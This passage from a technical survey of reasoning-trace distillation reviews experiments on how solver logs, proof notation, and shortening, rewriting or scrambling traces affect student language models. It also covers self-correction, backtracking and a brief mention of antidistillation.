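Chen and colleagues also replaced their narrated mathematics programs with ordinary written solutions. Their Qwen-2.5-Coder student scored about the same on MATH, with 51.1% after training on the written solutions and 50.8% after training on the narrated programs. On a test of predicting program output, it scored 17.4% with the written solutions and 35.5% with the narrated programs. The narrated programs were most useful for tasks that resemble running a program.

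### Symbols or sentences

Translating a trace changes its content as well as its notation, because the translator adds explanations. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of notation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 12,700 logic problems with known proofs, written either in English or in one of three symbolic styles. The structured style defines every symbol before using it, the filtered style also leaves out unnecessary facts, and the direct style skips the definitions. Their evaluation framework, FineLogic, measures both final answers and individual steps.

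| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FLD | ProntoQA | Multi-LogiEval | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 64.6 | 40.5 | 54.7 |
| English proofs | 67.5 | 99.6 | 71.3 | 57.1 |
| Symbolic, structured | 63.2 | 99.8 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| Symbolic, filtered | 66.7 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Symbolic, direct | 52.8 | 98.8 | 53.9 | 48.3 |

The training problems came from FLD and ProntoQA, and on those two tests the best symbolic style nearly matched English. On Multi-LogiEval, which was new to the students, English led by 11.6 points. FOLIO was also new, but it has only 203 questions and no style improved the score much. Notation therefore mattered most when the student had to apply its training to a different kind of problem.

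Symbolic training did produce tidier proofs. Every step applied exactly one rule of logic in 24.7% of the structured-style student's solutions, against 13.0% of the English-trained student's. The effect on validity differed between student models. Every step was valid in 35.0% of the structured-style student's solutions and 40.9% of the English-trained student's, but when the student was a Qwen model, the figures were 35.3% with structured-style training and 27.6% with English.

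### When a solver is worth using as a teacher

A working solver can guarantee that every step in the training data is valid, but these experiments show that this does little to ensure that the student's own steps are valid. Even after training on known proofs, Zhou and colleagues' students wrote at least one invalid step in most of their solutions. When a model translates the solver's traces, it can also introduce mistakes before the student trains on them.

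Programs can generate an almost unlimited supply of traces, but only for problems they can solve, and long searches make poor training text. Lehnert and colleagues dropped Sokoban logs over 10,000 tokens, though some reached almost 100,000. Gandhi and colleagues used only problems with four numbers, partly because searches with five can take 60,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues discarded narrations over 8,000 tokens. Such limits remove the problems that need the most search, much as rejection sampling removes the ones a teacher model gets wrong.

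Teaching a solver's method to a language model is useful mainly if the skill transfers to problems that have no solver, because anyone with a good solver can just run it. The students trained from scratch were tested only on new examples of the puzzle they had trained on, and Gandhi and colleagues leave open whether search skills transfer from formal problems to informal ones. Training on execution traces does help on some tests outside programming, but so far the evidence comes from narrated versions of the traces.

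Solvers let researchers control the content of traces in ways that no other teacher does. An experimenter can keep the problems fixed and change only the search strategy, the number of dead ends or the order of steps, or can swap the logs of different problems. The results still need checking on pretrained students, because a 17-million-parameter model trained only on Countdown has no previously learned patterns for an unfamiliar format to disrupt.

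None of these studies trains one pretrained student on solver logs and another on a reasoning model's long traces for the same problems. Countdown would suit that experiment, since a program can check every calculation in both kinds of trace. Training a third student on the solver logs rewritten in the reasoning model's style would separate the effect of the search from the effect of the wording.

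## How much of a long trace can be cut before the student learns less?

Which parts of a trace are cut matters more than how many. Developers can usually remove repeated attempts and checking done after the answer is settled without harming the student, and doing so sometimes improves it. Training on only the first half of each trace lowers the student's accuracy by between a tenth and a quarter. If another model rewrites each trace in a few sentences, the student loses a few points on easy questions but loses most of the benefit on competition mathematics.

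### Three ways to shorten a trace

Here is what each method might leave of the long "make 13" trace from the first section:

| Method | Text that remains |
|---|---|
| Truncating | Let me add everything first: 2 + 3 + 7 = 12. One short. Maybe multiply the bigger numbers: 3 × 7 = 21, and |
| Deleting chosen parts | Let me add everything first: 2 + 3 + 7 = 12. One short. Wait, what about the smaller two? 2 × 3 = 6, and 6 + 7 = 13. |
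| Rewriting | Multiply the smaller two: 2 × 3 = 6, and 6 + 7 = 13. |

Truncating a trace is the simplest way to shorten it, but it can remove the solution. Deleting selected parts keeps the teacher's wording, but a person or model has to decide which parts matter. Rewriting the trace produces the shortest text, but it replaces the teacher's style with another model's, so a comparison with the original no longer tests only the effect of length.

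### Rewriting 283,000 traces

Griot and colleagues tested rewriting on correct traces from two teachers. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B wrote 283,335 of them and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B wrote 281,911, for questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense. Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B each rewrote every trace, with instructions to keep the essential steps, key insights and final answer. The Llama versions were 14.2% as long as the Qwen originals, and the Ministral versions were 8.6% as long. The original gpt-oss traces were about half as long as Qwen's, and the Llama and Ministral versions kept 21.0% and 14.7% of their length.

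The students were Qwen3.5 base models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20B. The team trained all four with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. It also trained the first three separately with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. Training on three versions of each teacher's traces took 42 runs, and six runs on final answers alone brought the total to 48. In seven further runs, the team trained students on the original Qwen traces cut to the length of the Ministral versions. The table gives the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly with Qwen as the teacher.

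| Student and training method | Original traces | Rewritten by Llama | Rewritten by Ministral | Cut to Ministral length | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B, LoRA | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen 0.8B, full | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 8B, LoRA | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, full | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 9B, LoRA | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
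| Qwen 9B, full | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| gpt-oss 20B, full | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 76.9 | – |

The original traces gave better results than the rewritten ones in every row. They also did so in all seven comparisons with gpt-oss-120B as the teacher, where the better rewritten version scored 3.6 to 8.3 points lower. Mistakes in the rewriting are unlikely to be the main reason, because gpt-oss-120B, used as a judge, rated about 98% of the rewritten Qwen traces as faithful to the originals.

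In exchange, the students' median reasoning was 3 to 19 times shorter after training on rewritten traces. With full fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter student averaged 1,814 tokens per answer after training on the original Qwen traces and 223 after training on the Llama versions. Its training time also fell from 3.3 hours to 1.0, although this excludes the time spent running a 70-billion-parameter model over every trace.

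### What the control runs add

Most of the answer-only runs with full fine-tuning failed in ways unrelated to reasoning. The two Qwen students wrote until they hit the output limit on 99.9% of questions, and the Llama student wrote only two tokens per answer. The LoRA runs were stable, so they make a better baseline. Relative to that baseline, the Llama-rewritten traces kept 84% of the gain for the 0.8-billion-parameter student and 45% for the Llama student, compared with the 60% calculated earlier for the 9-billion-parameter student.

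In the truncation control, the correct final answer still followed each cut trace. Averaged over all questions, this crude cut did slightly better than the Ministral rewriting for the two largest students. But only 1,753 of the test questions were mathematics, and more than three times as many were medical. Separating the two subjects changes the picture:

| Training data for Qwen 9B, LoRA | Mathematics | Medicine |
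|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 94.3 | 75.5 |
| Rewritten by Llama | 90.4 | 71.5 |
| Rewritten by Ministral | 88.9 | 69.5 |
| Cut to Ministral length | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Answers only | 31.9 | 65.3 |

The truncated version keeps roughly the first 8% of the reasoning, which will seldom reach the solution to a mathematics problem, so the student learns to jump from an unfinished attempt to an answer. The opening of a trace for a multiple-choice medical question may already mention the relevant facts. The Llama-rewritten traces kept 94% of the gain in mathematics but only 61% in medicine. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces are dense with details such as drug names and doses, so each lost token does more harm.

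Rewritten traces beat the originals in one case. The Llama student scored 58.1% in mathematics after LoRA training on Llama-rewritten Qwen traces and 45.8% after training on the originals. But the student trained on the originals hit the output limit on 15.4% of all test questions, and a higher limit might reverse the result. About three quarters of the mathematics questions were grade-school word problems, so these experiments provide little evidence about harder mathematics.

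### Comparing at equal cost

In a single pass over the data, the 9-billion-parameter student trained on 635 million tokens with the original Qwen traces, 102 million with the Llama versions and 74 million with the Ministral versions. The students trained on the original traces did better, but they had six to nine times as many training tokens. They probably also had more updates, because the training program packs short traces together into fixed-length sequences. The results are a good guide for a developer who has a fixed set of problems and plans one pass, but they do not show that students learn less per token from rewritten traces.

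An equal-compute test would need at least two comparisons. The first would train a student on the Llama versions for about six passes, to see whether repetition closes the gap with one pass over the originals. The second would train another student on the original traces for about 45,000 of the problems, which also comes to 102 million tokens, to see whether detailed traces help more than a wider range of problems. Each run would need its own learning rate. At test time, the student that writes short answers could take a majority vote over eight attempts using about as many tokens as one long answer.

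### Cutting the end or the middle

In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) cut the second half of each training example, including the final answer. They used five public collections of traces, with Qwen3 base models as students, and averaged 64 runs on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Across the students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, training on the first half kept about 91% of the accuracy from full examples and halved the training time. The drop in accuracy varied between collections. On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 32.2% with one collection, but from 27.8% to 22.2% with another. In the two collections where the team also tried the second half, students learned much less from it than from the first.

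In samples from the five collections, the correct answer first appeared between 41% and 56% of the way through the example on average. Much of what followed was checking and restating. This helps explain why the cut did so much less harm than the truncation control in Griot and colleagues' experiments. The cut also left far more of the trace and did not attach an answer to an unfinished attempt, so the student saw no examples of stopping early.

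The 91% figure is the share of accuracy kept, and it depends on the training method. Half of the training loss came from matching the teacher's token probabilities, which plain SFT does not use. When Chen and colleagues tried SFT alone with one student and one collection, accuracy fell from 18.2% to 13.4% on AIME 2024 and from 20.0% to 16.0% on AIME 2025, so the student kept only 74% and 80% of its accuracy. Chen and colleagues also used only examples under about 4,000 tokens, which is shorter than DeepSeek's average distillation sample.

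Hwang and colleagues removed the middle of long traces instead. They treated each block of text between blank lines as a step and kept the first 100 and last 100 steps of each s1K trace. This shortened only the traces with more than 200 steps and removed about 20% of all tokens. For the longer traces in OpenThoughts3, they kept 200 steps at each end.

With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student, the average over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500 rose from 73.5% to 75.2%. Most of that rise came from four more correct attempts out of 90 on AIME. Smaller Qwen students gained between 0.6 and 1.7 points, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained nothing. The differences are too small to show that the cut helps, but it seems to save a fifth of the tokens without lowering accuracy.

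Both ends of the trace matter, especially for weaker students. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on only the first 200 steps, its average score fell from 63.9% to 61.0%, and with only the last 200 it fell to 57.0%. Across several students, removing the middle also tended not to help those with low scores on general knowledge tests. Hwang and colleagues think only a capable student can fill in the missing steps.

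### Removing what comes after the answer

Many traces continue after reaching a well-supported answer. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an editing model to find that point in 4,780 correct mathematics traces and delete the reasoning after it, leaving the earlier words unchanged. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 45.7% on three mathematics tests after training on the shortened traces, compared with 36.3% after training on the full ones. With traces from a second teacher, the cuts raised the average from 41.1% to 49.8%.

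The position of the cut mattered more than its size. The team trained a small model to imitate the editor, and the same student scored 49.3% when trained on traces cut at the points this model predicted. When the team instead cut random amounts from the end, matched to the same average length, the student scored 29.0%, worse than with full traces. A separate model also gave the correct answer a lower probability as the team added more of the deleted text to the earlier reasoning.

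Some of this improvement may be recovery from damage. The Llama student already had instruction training, and He and colleagues give no score for it before the new training, so we can't calculate how much of the gain is recovery. They also tested it at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token and can easily get stuck in a loop. In one example, a student trained on full traces reaches two different answers and keeps comparing them until it runs out of tokens. A stronger student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gained only about 2 points, mainly by solving two or three more problems on a small competition set.

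### Removing repeated and failed approaches

A trace can also repeat itself before it finds the answer. In *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide traces from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 into separate approaches and checks. They grouped similar ones, removed repeats while keeping at least one from each group, and lightly rewrote the text to make it flow. In a second version, they also removed approaches that led to wrong answers. Each cell in the table gives the scores on AIME 2024 and MATH500.

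| Student and teacher | Full traces | Without repeats | Without repeats or wrong approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, QwQ | 33.3 / 85.3 | 40.0 / 87.7 | 33.3 / 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1 | 46.7 / 91.7 | 53.3 / 91.4 | 40.0 / 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, QwQ | 16.7 / 65.3 | 23.3 / 69.7 | 15.0 / 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1 | 6.7 / 61.7 | 8.3 / 62.8 | 6.7 / 65.5 |

The AIME gains from removing repeated approaches amount to two problems at most. They are also erratic, since removing only one or two repeats lowered the Qwen student's score with R1 traces from 46.7% to 38.3%. On MATH500, where results are steadier, removing repeats left scores about the same or raised them by up to 4.4 points. Removing wrong approaches as well lowered three of the four students' scores by 3.2 to 6.9 points, though the smallest student gained 2.7 points. Luo and colleagues think wrong approaches help because they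 add variety and show the student how to correct itself.

### Rewriting solutions to hard problems

Hwang and colleagues also tested rewriting and got much worse results than Griot and colleagues did. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to shorten the s1K traces by about half, ten blocks at a time, while keeping every essential step. The 32-billion-parameter student's average score fell from 73.5% to 60.1% with the Claude versions and to 49.6% with the Gemini versions. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 64.4% to 33.3% with Claude's and to 17.8% with Gemini's.

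Luo and colleagues tested the same model without additional training, and it scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 and 82.6% on MATH500. The student trained on the traces Gemini rewrote scored 17.8% and 82.7%. If the two teams' test settings are comparable, Gemini's rewriting removed the whole benefit of training on the traces, and Claude's kept about 30% of the AIME gain.

Griot and colleagues' students lost far less, even though their traces were compressed much more. One likely reason is that their tests were easier, since a grade-school problem needs only a few steps and a short trace can include them all. The amount of data also differed. A student that sees only 1,000 examples probably learns a way of working from them, such as trying an approach and checking it, and rewriting the traces can remove this. Hwang and colleagues suspect that rewriting disrupts the word patterns and structure of the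 reasoning. Testing Griot and colleagues' students on AIME would help show how much of the difference comes from the tests.

### Is length itself the cause?

Longer traces do not necessarily teach better. Griot and colleagues' original gpt-oss traces contained about half as many tokens as their original Qwen traces, yet students trained on them scored at least as high. With full fine-tuning, the 0.8-billion-parameter student scored 57.7% with the gpt-oss originals and 53.2% with the Qwen ones. The Llama student scored 75.4% and 71.5%, and the 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6% with both. However, the teachers differ in more than length, and the longer traces also made the two weaker students hit the output limit more often.

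The controls also suggest that extra length helps when it contains steps that the student needs. In experiments by He and colleagues, removing the same average amount of text in two different ways led to scores 20 points apart. In Griot and colleagues' experiments, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 88.9% in mathematics after training on one dataset and 61.2% after training on another with the same number of tokens.

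Very small students can learn less from shorter traces too. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether one event in a text caused another. The untrained model nearly always said yes, so its accuracy was 84.6 points higher on pairs with a causal link than on pairs without one. Training reduced this gap to 59.8 points with traces averaging 242 tokens, 34.7 with traces averaging 317, and 30.6 with traces averaging 482. Zhao and Yan credit the longer traces' fuller explanations and additional steps, although the three sets came from different models or prompts. Even their longest traces would count as short in the other studies.

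### Small students and long traces

Zhao and Yan compare their result with *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, in which Li, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that students with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learn better from short traces or weaker teachers. Griot and colleagues' 0.8-billion-parameter student did best with original traces, which seems to contradict that finding.

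The two findings are consistent if a trace written concisely affects a student differently from one shortened afterward. Among the original traces, the 0.8-billion-parameter student did better with the shorter ones, gaining about 4 points when gpt-oss replaced the other teacher, while the 9-billion-parameter student gained almost nothing. The smaller student got worse only when another model compressed the traces further. A teacher that writes concisely can still include every step, but heavy compression is likely to merge or drop steps that a weak student cannot fill in.

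How much compression a small student can tolerate also depends on the teacher. With LoRA and the wordy Qwen teacher, the smallest student lost only 2.2 points when trained on the better rewritten version. With the more concise gpt-oss teacher, it lost 5.9 points, while the 9-billion-parameter student lost 3.7.

These differences may not show up on hard tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters stayed near their starting scores on AIME no matter how much of each trace they saw. The 4-billion-parameter student could learn from the traces, and did about as well with an 8-billion-parameter teacher as with a 32-billion-parameter one (24.3% and 23.4% on AIME 2024 with the largest collection, for example). However, the teachers in this comparison only supplied token probabilities for the same traces, so it doesn't show how well students learn from traces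 written by weaker teachers.

### Choosing a length

Developers should first remove repeated approaches and anything after the answer is settled, while keeping the teacher's wording and distinct failed approaches. How much further to cut depends on the student, the task and the cost of long outputs. The size limits below are rough because no study has tested many student sizes on the same traces.

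- **Students of 4 billion parameters or more, on hard mathematics or science:** Keep the rest of the trace. If training costs too much, drop the middle of the longest traces before trying to train on only the first half, and avoid rewriting.
- **The same students, on easier questions with a tight output budget:** Use rewritten traces of a few hundred tokens. In Griot and colleagues' tests, the 9-billion-parameter student gave up 3 to 5 points for answers about 5 to 11 times shorter. Check specialised subjects such as medicine separately, since the average can hide larger losses.
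- **Students of 3 billion parameters or fewer:** Choose a teacher that writes short but complete traces, and do not compress them further without testing. Compare lengths on problems that the student can sometimes solve.
- **Students that already write long traces:** Prune the traces in a further round of fine-tuning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning the Unsurprising*, did this for programming with two of DeepSeek's distilled students, removing steps whose first token was easy to predict. On part of LiveCodeBench, their method reached 36.2% with 23.5% fewer output tokens than the strongest alternative they tested.

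Developers should count how often a student of any size reaches the output limit. If this happens on more than a few percent of questions, they should raise the limit or shorten the traces before deciding which version of the traces teaches better.

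## Is it the steps, their order, the self-correction or the wording that teaches?

A student needs steps that follow from one another. In the most complete experiment on this question, a student kept roughly two thirds to three quarters of its gain when its training traces had wrong answers, had most of their digits replaced with random ones, or had words such as "wait" removed. It kept very little when the steps were in random order. The effect of self-correction is harder to judge. Students quickly learn to backtrack as often as their teacher, but seeing more corrected answers has not made them better at correcting their own. The best number of dead ends in a trace depends on the task.

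### One change at a time

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces in which QwQ-32B-Preview reached the right answer. They then trained fresh copies of the same model on altered versions of the traces, changing one property at a time and keeping the training settings the same.

Some versions changed the content of the steps: the team used an equal number of traces that ended with a wrong answer, replaced digits in the correct traces with random ones, or removed keywords such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Other versions changed how the steps fit together. The team had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct divide each trace at every check, backtrack or change of approach, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. The written solution after each trace stayed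 intact in these versions.

The table shows the results on MATH500, AIME and two other sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 | – |
| Unaltered | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 | 74% |
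| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | none |
| All keywords removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 63.0 | 73% |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 | 16% |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 | none |
| All steps replaced | 77.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 | none |

The shares of the gain that students kept depend on the untrained student's average score. The paper's table gives this average as 56.7, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, which the paper uses elsewhere. With the correct figure of 54.2, the student trained on wrong answers kept 74% of the gain ((63.1 − 54.2) / (66.3 − 54.2)).

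The correction matters most for shuffling. Against the baseline of 56.7, the student trained on shuffled steps seems to have got slightly worse. Against 54.2, it gained 1.9 points, mostly by solving two more AIME problems. Shuffling therefore removed most, perhaps all, of the benefit, but did not clearly harm the student. Deleting or replacing every step clearly harmed it against either baseline. The version published in November 2025, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, is more cautious. It drops the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" and concludes that disrupted steps bring smaller improvements or make the student worse.

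Gaps of two or three points mean little here, because one AIME problem moves the four-test average by 0.8 points. Removing 20% of the keywords gave an average of 62.3, removing half gave 65.9 and removing all gave 63.0, which makes no sense as a trend. The roughly three-point costs of wrong answers and missing keywords could be partly noise, but the ten-point cost of shuffling is too large for that. It also grew as the team altered more of each trace:

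| Alteration | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

### Why random digits did so little harm

The SFT loss may explain why a student can learn mathematics from traces in which most digits are random. If a program replaces 70% of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit is left alone 30% of the time and drawn by chance another 7%. It therefore appears 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies perfectly would still give the right digit the highest probability.

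When the program replaces every digit, all ten digits become equally likely, so the student learns to write random numbers and its average falls to 2.7. Students can evidently tolerate a lot of noise in the numbers, but they need some correct ones.

Removing keywords can also leave the self-correction in place. If we cut "Wait, what about the smaller two?" from the "make 13" trace, the failed attempt, the words "Too big" and the new attempt all remain, so a student can still learn to abandon a bad approach. The result shows that the student doesn't need most of the vocabulary of self-correction, but not whether it needs the self-correction itself.

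### Keywords and length without the accuracy

The students trained on disrupted steps show that copying the style of a long trace is not enough to raise scores. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student wrote an average of 6,798 tokens and 90 keywords per AIME problem, compared with 825 tokens and practically no keywords before training. Its average score was almost the same, at 54.2 before training and 53.5 after.

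Deletion also shortens the traces, so the lost length could explain part of this result. Shuffling avoids this problem because it keeps all of the text. The student trained on fully shuffled steps wrote 18,054 tokens per AIME problem and used 210 keywords, compared with 13,088 tokens and 143 keywords for the student trained on unaltered traces.

The student trained on shuffled traces opened more than 92% of its answers with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. In a shuffled trace, a correction can come before the mistake it corrects, so the student learns that corrections can appear anywhere. The student trained on traces with replaced steps made similar errors, such as starting a "Case 2" with no "Case 1".

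Deleting every step leaves only the finished solution. A student trained on these solutions wrote about 600 tokens per problem and did worse than before training. Li and colleagues also trained the student on short worked solutions from a public collection, NuminaMath-CoT, and the student's average score fell further, to 43.8. Strong students also lost accuracy when trained on polished human solutions.

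Deleting random steps from reasoning traces harms students less when the traces are repetitive. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) removed random steps from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. Students did much worse when trained on the shortened gpt-oss traces instead of the full ones, but shortening the R1 traces did little harm and sometimes improved results, probably because R1's traces contain more side branches that the solution does not use.

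### Does self-correction teach students to correct themselves?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested this by tracking candidate answers, meaning any answer to the whole problem in a trace. They chose 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written two kinds of correct trace, one in which it replaced a wrong candidate with the right answer and one in which all its candidates were right and it only confirmed them. They trained students on five mixtures, using the correcting trace for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems.

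Changing the share of correcting traces in the mixture made no consistent difference. After a wrong candidate, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's next candidate was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 3.6% to 4.6% of the time. Neither rate rose as the share increased. Each student's accuracy varied by only 1.7 points across the mixtures.

This is good evidence that examples of corrected answers do not teach students to correct answers. It is weaker evidence about self-correction in general, because a trace can abandon several approaches before it reaches a candidate answer. The measure doesn't count those changes of approach, so even the traces in the 0% mixture may contain many of them.

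In another experiment, Kang and colleagues cut traces at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth and had the teacher write an ending each time. Every dataset had 28 million tokens, so the traces with six candidates covered only 3,405 problems, while those with one covered 6,754. Even so, students trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. They suggest that the extra text shows students several ways to solve the same problem.

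This result seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that students improve when developers delete whatever follows a well-supported answer. But cutting a trace at the first candidate answer shortens it earlier and removes every check. He and colleagues also saw their clearest gains with a smaller student. So it seems sensible to keep the first few checks, especially if they use a different method, and to test whether later ones help.

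*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) proposes why SFT fails to teach correction. To correct a mistake, a model has to decide to try again and then make a better attempt. SFT raises the probability of the whole trace without separating these two skills, so the student learns to write reflective text but not when to use it. The paper argues that reinforcement learning can teach the decision, but Kang and colleagues' measurements give this little support. In two models that had reinforcement learning after SFT, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while later corrections added only 0.3 and 0.1.

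Studies in other subjects do find a benefit from showing students corrections. In *LogicTrack* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B did better on every logic benchmark when its training traces included backtracking. *MedReflect* (2025) used 2,000 medical examples in which the model questions its reasoning and then answers its own questions. Training on these worked better than training on versions with no reflection. Keeping only the questions or only the answers also helped, but less. Since the fuller examples contain more text and more medical facts, the gain may not come from self-correction itself.

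### How many dead ends to include

Puzzles allow a more exact test because a program can put a chosen number of dead ends into each trace. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned students on traces with a fixed number of backtracks, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They counted one backtrack each time a trace entered a wrong branch, returned to the last good decision and continued correctly. The puzzles included Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D, in which the student has to find the rule that transforms a row of cells.

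Each cell gives final accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, in that order. All three had instruction training.

| Puzzle | No backtracks | 1 backtrack | 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 3 (10 for Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 90.1 / 94.1 / 91.5 | 86.9 / 92.1 / 85.3 | 86.1 / 89.3 / 87.2 | 84.8 / 91.4 / 82.6 |
| Countdown | 38.9 / 38.6 / 37.6 | 69.7 / 59.4 / 63.0 | 60.8 / 57.7 / 48.2 | 32.4 / 31.4 / 44.4 |
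| Sudoku | 14.4 / 11.8 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 20.8 / 23.4 | 28.9 / 32.1 / 25.2 | 0.0 / 28.0 / 26.9 |

All three students did best with no backtracks on Arc 1D, one on Countdown, and five or ten on Sudoku. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that backtracking helps more on Sudoku than on Countdown. The smallest Qwen student scored zero on Sudoku after training with one backtrack or ten, but 28.9% with five. Such jumps suggest that reinforcement learning sometimes failed altogether, so the exact best number is uncertain.

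These scores were also measured after reinforcement learning, so they show which traces best prepare a model for that training. The same traces might rank differently after SFT alone. Still, length doesn't easily explain the Countdown results, since accuracy rises by 21 to 31 points with one backtrack and then falls as the traces get longer.

Long model traces can also contain too many changes of direction. Li, Xi and colleagues removed the DeepSeek-R1 traces that most often switched to a new idea before following the previous one through. Training on the remaining traces raised the average score on five mathematics tests by up to 3.6 points. The filter drops whole traces, so it may also have changed the mix of problems, probably by removing harder ones.

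Filtering traces by when they backtrack might work better than filtering by how often they do. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, analysed 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, the first clear backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4% to 5% of the segments in correct traces were backtracks, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Late clusters of backtracks may only mean that the model is stuck on a hard problem, and nobody seems to have trained students on traces chosen this way. The experiment would take little work, since the traces and labels already exist.

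### Students copy how often the teacher goes back

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. Their teacher, Kimi K3, was shown the correct product when it wrote the 40,000 traces. The team counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" as a rough measure of backtracking.

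Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote 11.9 backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens. The teacher's traces had 0.23, and after SFT the student wrote 0.27, while its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%. A student can therefore make large gains while losing nearly all of its visible backtracking, at least when it begins with little knowledge of the task. Without a comparison to traces with more backtracking, we can't tell whether those would have taught it better.

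The habit was hard to reverse with a prompt. When the team asked the student to consider alternatives, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.66, but accuracy did not improve. Asking it to think more made its reasoning about a third longer but did not help either. The student also gave up correct answers easily. When the team told it that its answer was wrong, regardless of whether it was, accuracy fell by 3.7 points compared with a neutral request to review the answer. After two further rounds of training on the student's own output, the drop grew to 9.2 points.

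SFT can change how often a student backtracks, even if the student already writes long traces. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which averaged 24.2 backtracks per trace on physics problems. Reinforcement learning left the average almost unchanged at 23.9. SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced it to 14.4, although the student's traces became longer.

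Both methods improved accuracy on every test set. SFT helped mostly on problems like those in the training set, while reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers. The two methods also differ in who writes the training text and whether the student sees failed attempts, so the lost backtracks may not explain the difference in results. To test this, researchers would need to run SFT on two sets of traces with different amounts of backtracking.

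Students may pick up these habits quickly because they already have some of what the habits require. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a pattern of internal activity in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and added it to DeepSeek's distilled version of that model. This made the distilled model backtrack more. Adding the same pattern to the base model did not, so distillation seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. This may also help explain why 20 traces were enough to change the student in Du and colleagues' experiments, and why Li and colleagues got similar results when they updated fewer than 5% of the student's parameters.

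### Antidistillation as a test of order and wording

Companies that sell access to reasoning models want traces that customers can read but competitors can't train on. Antidistillation methods alter a model's output to make it worse training data. These methods also help test which parts of a trace students learn from. If a change harms students but people barely notice it, it must have removed something the students needed.

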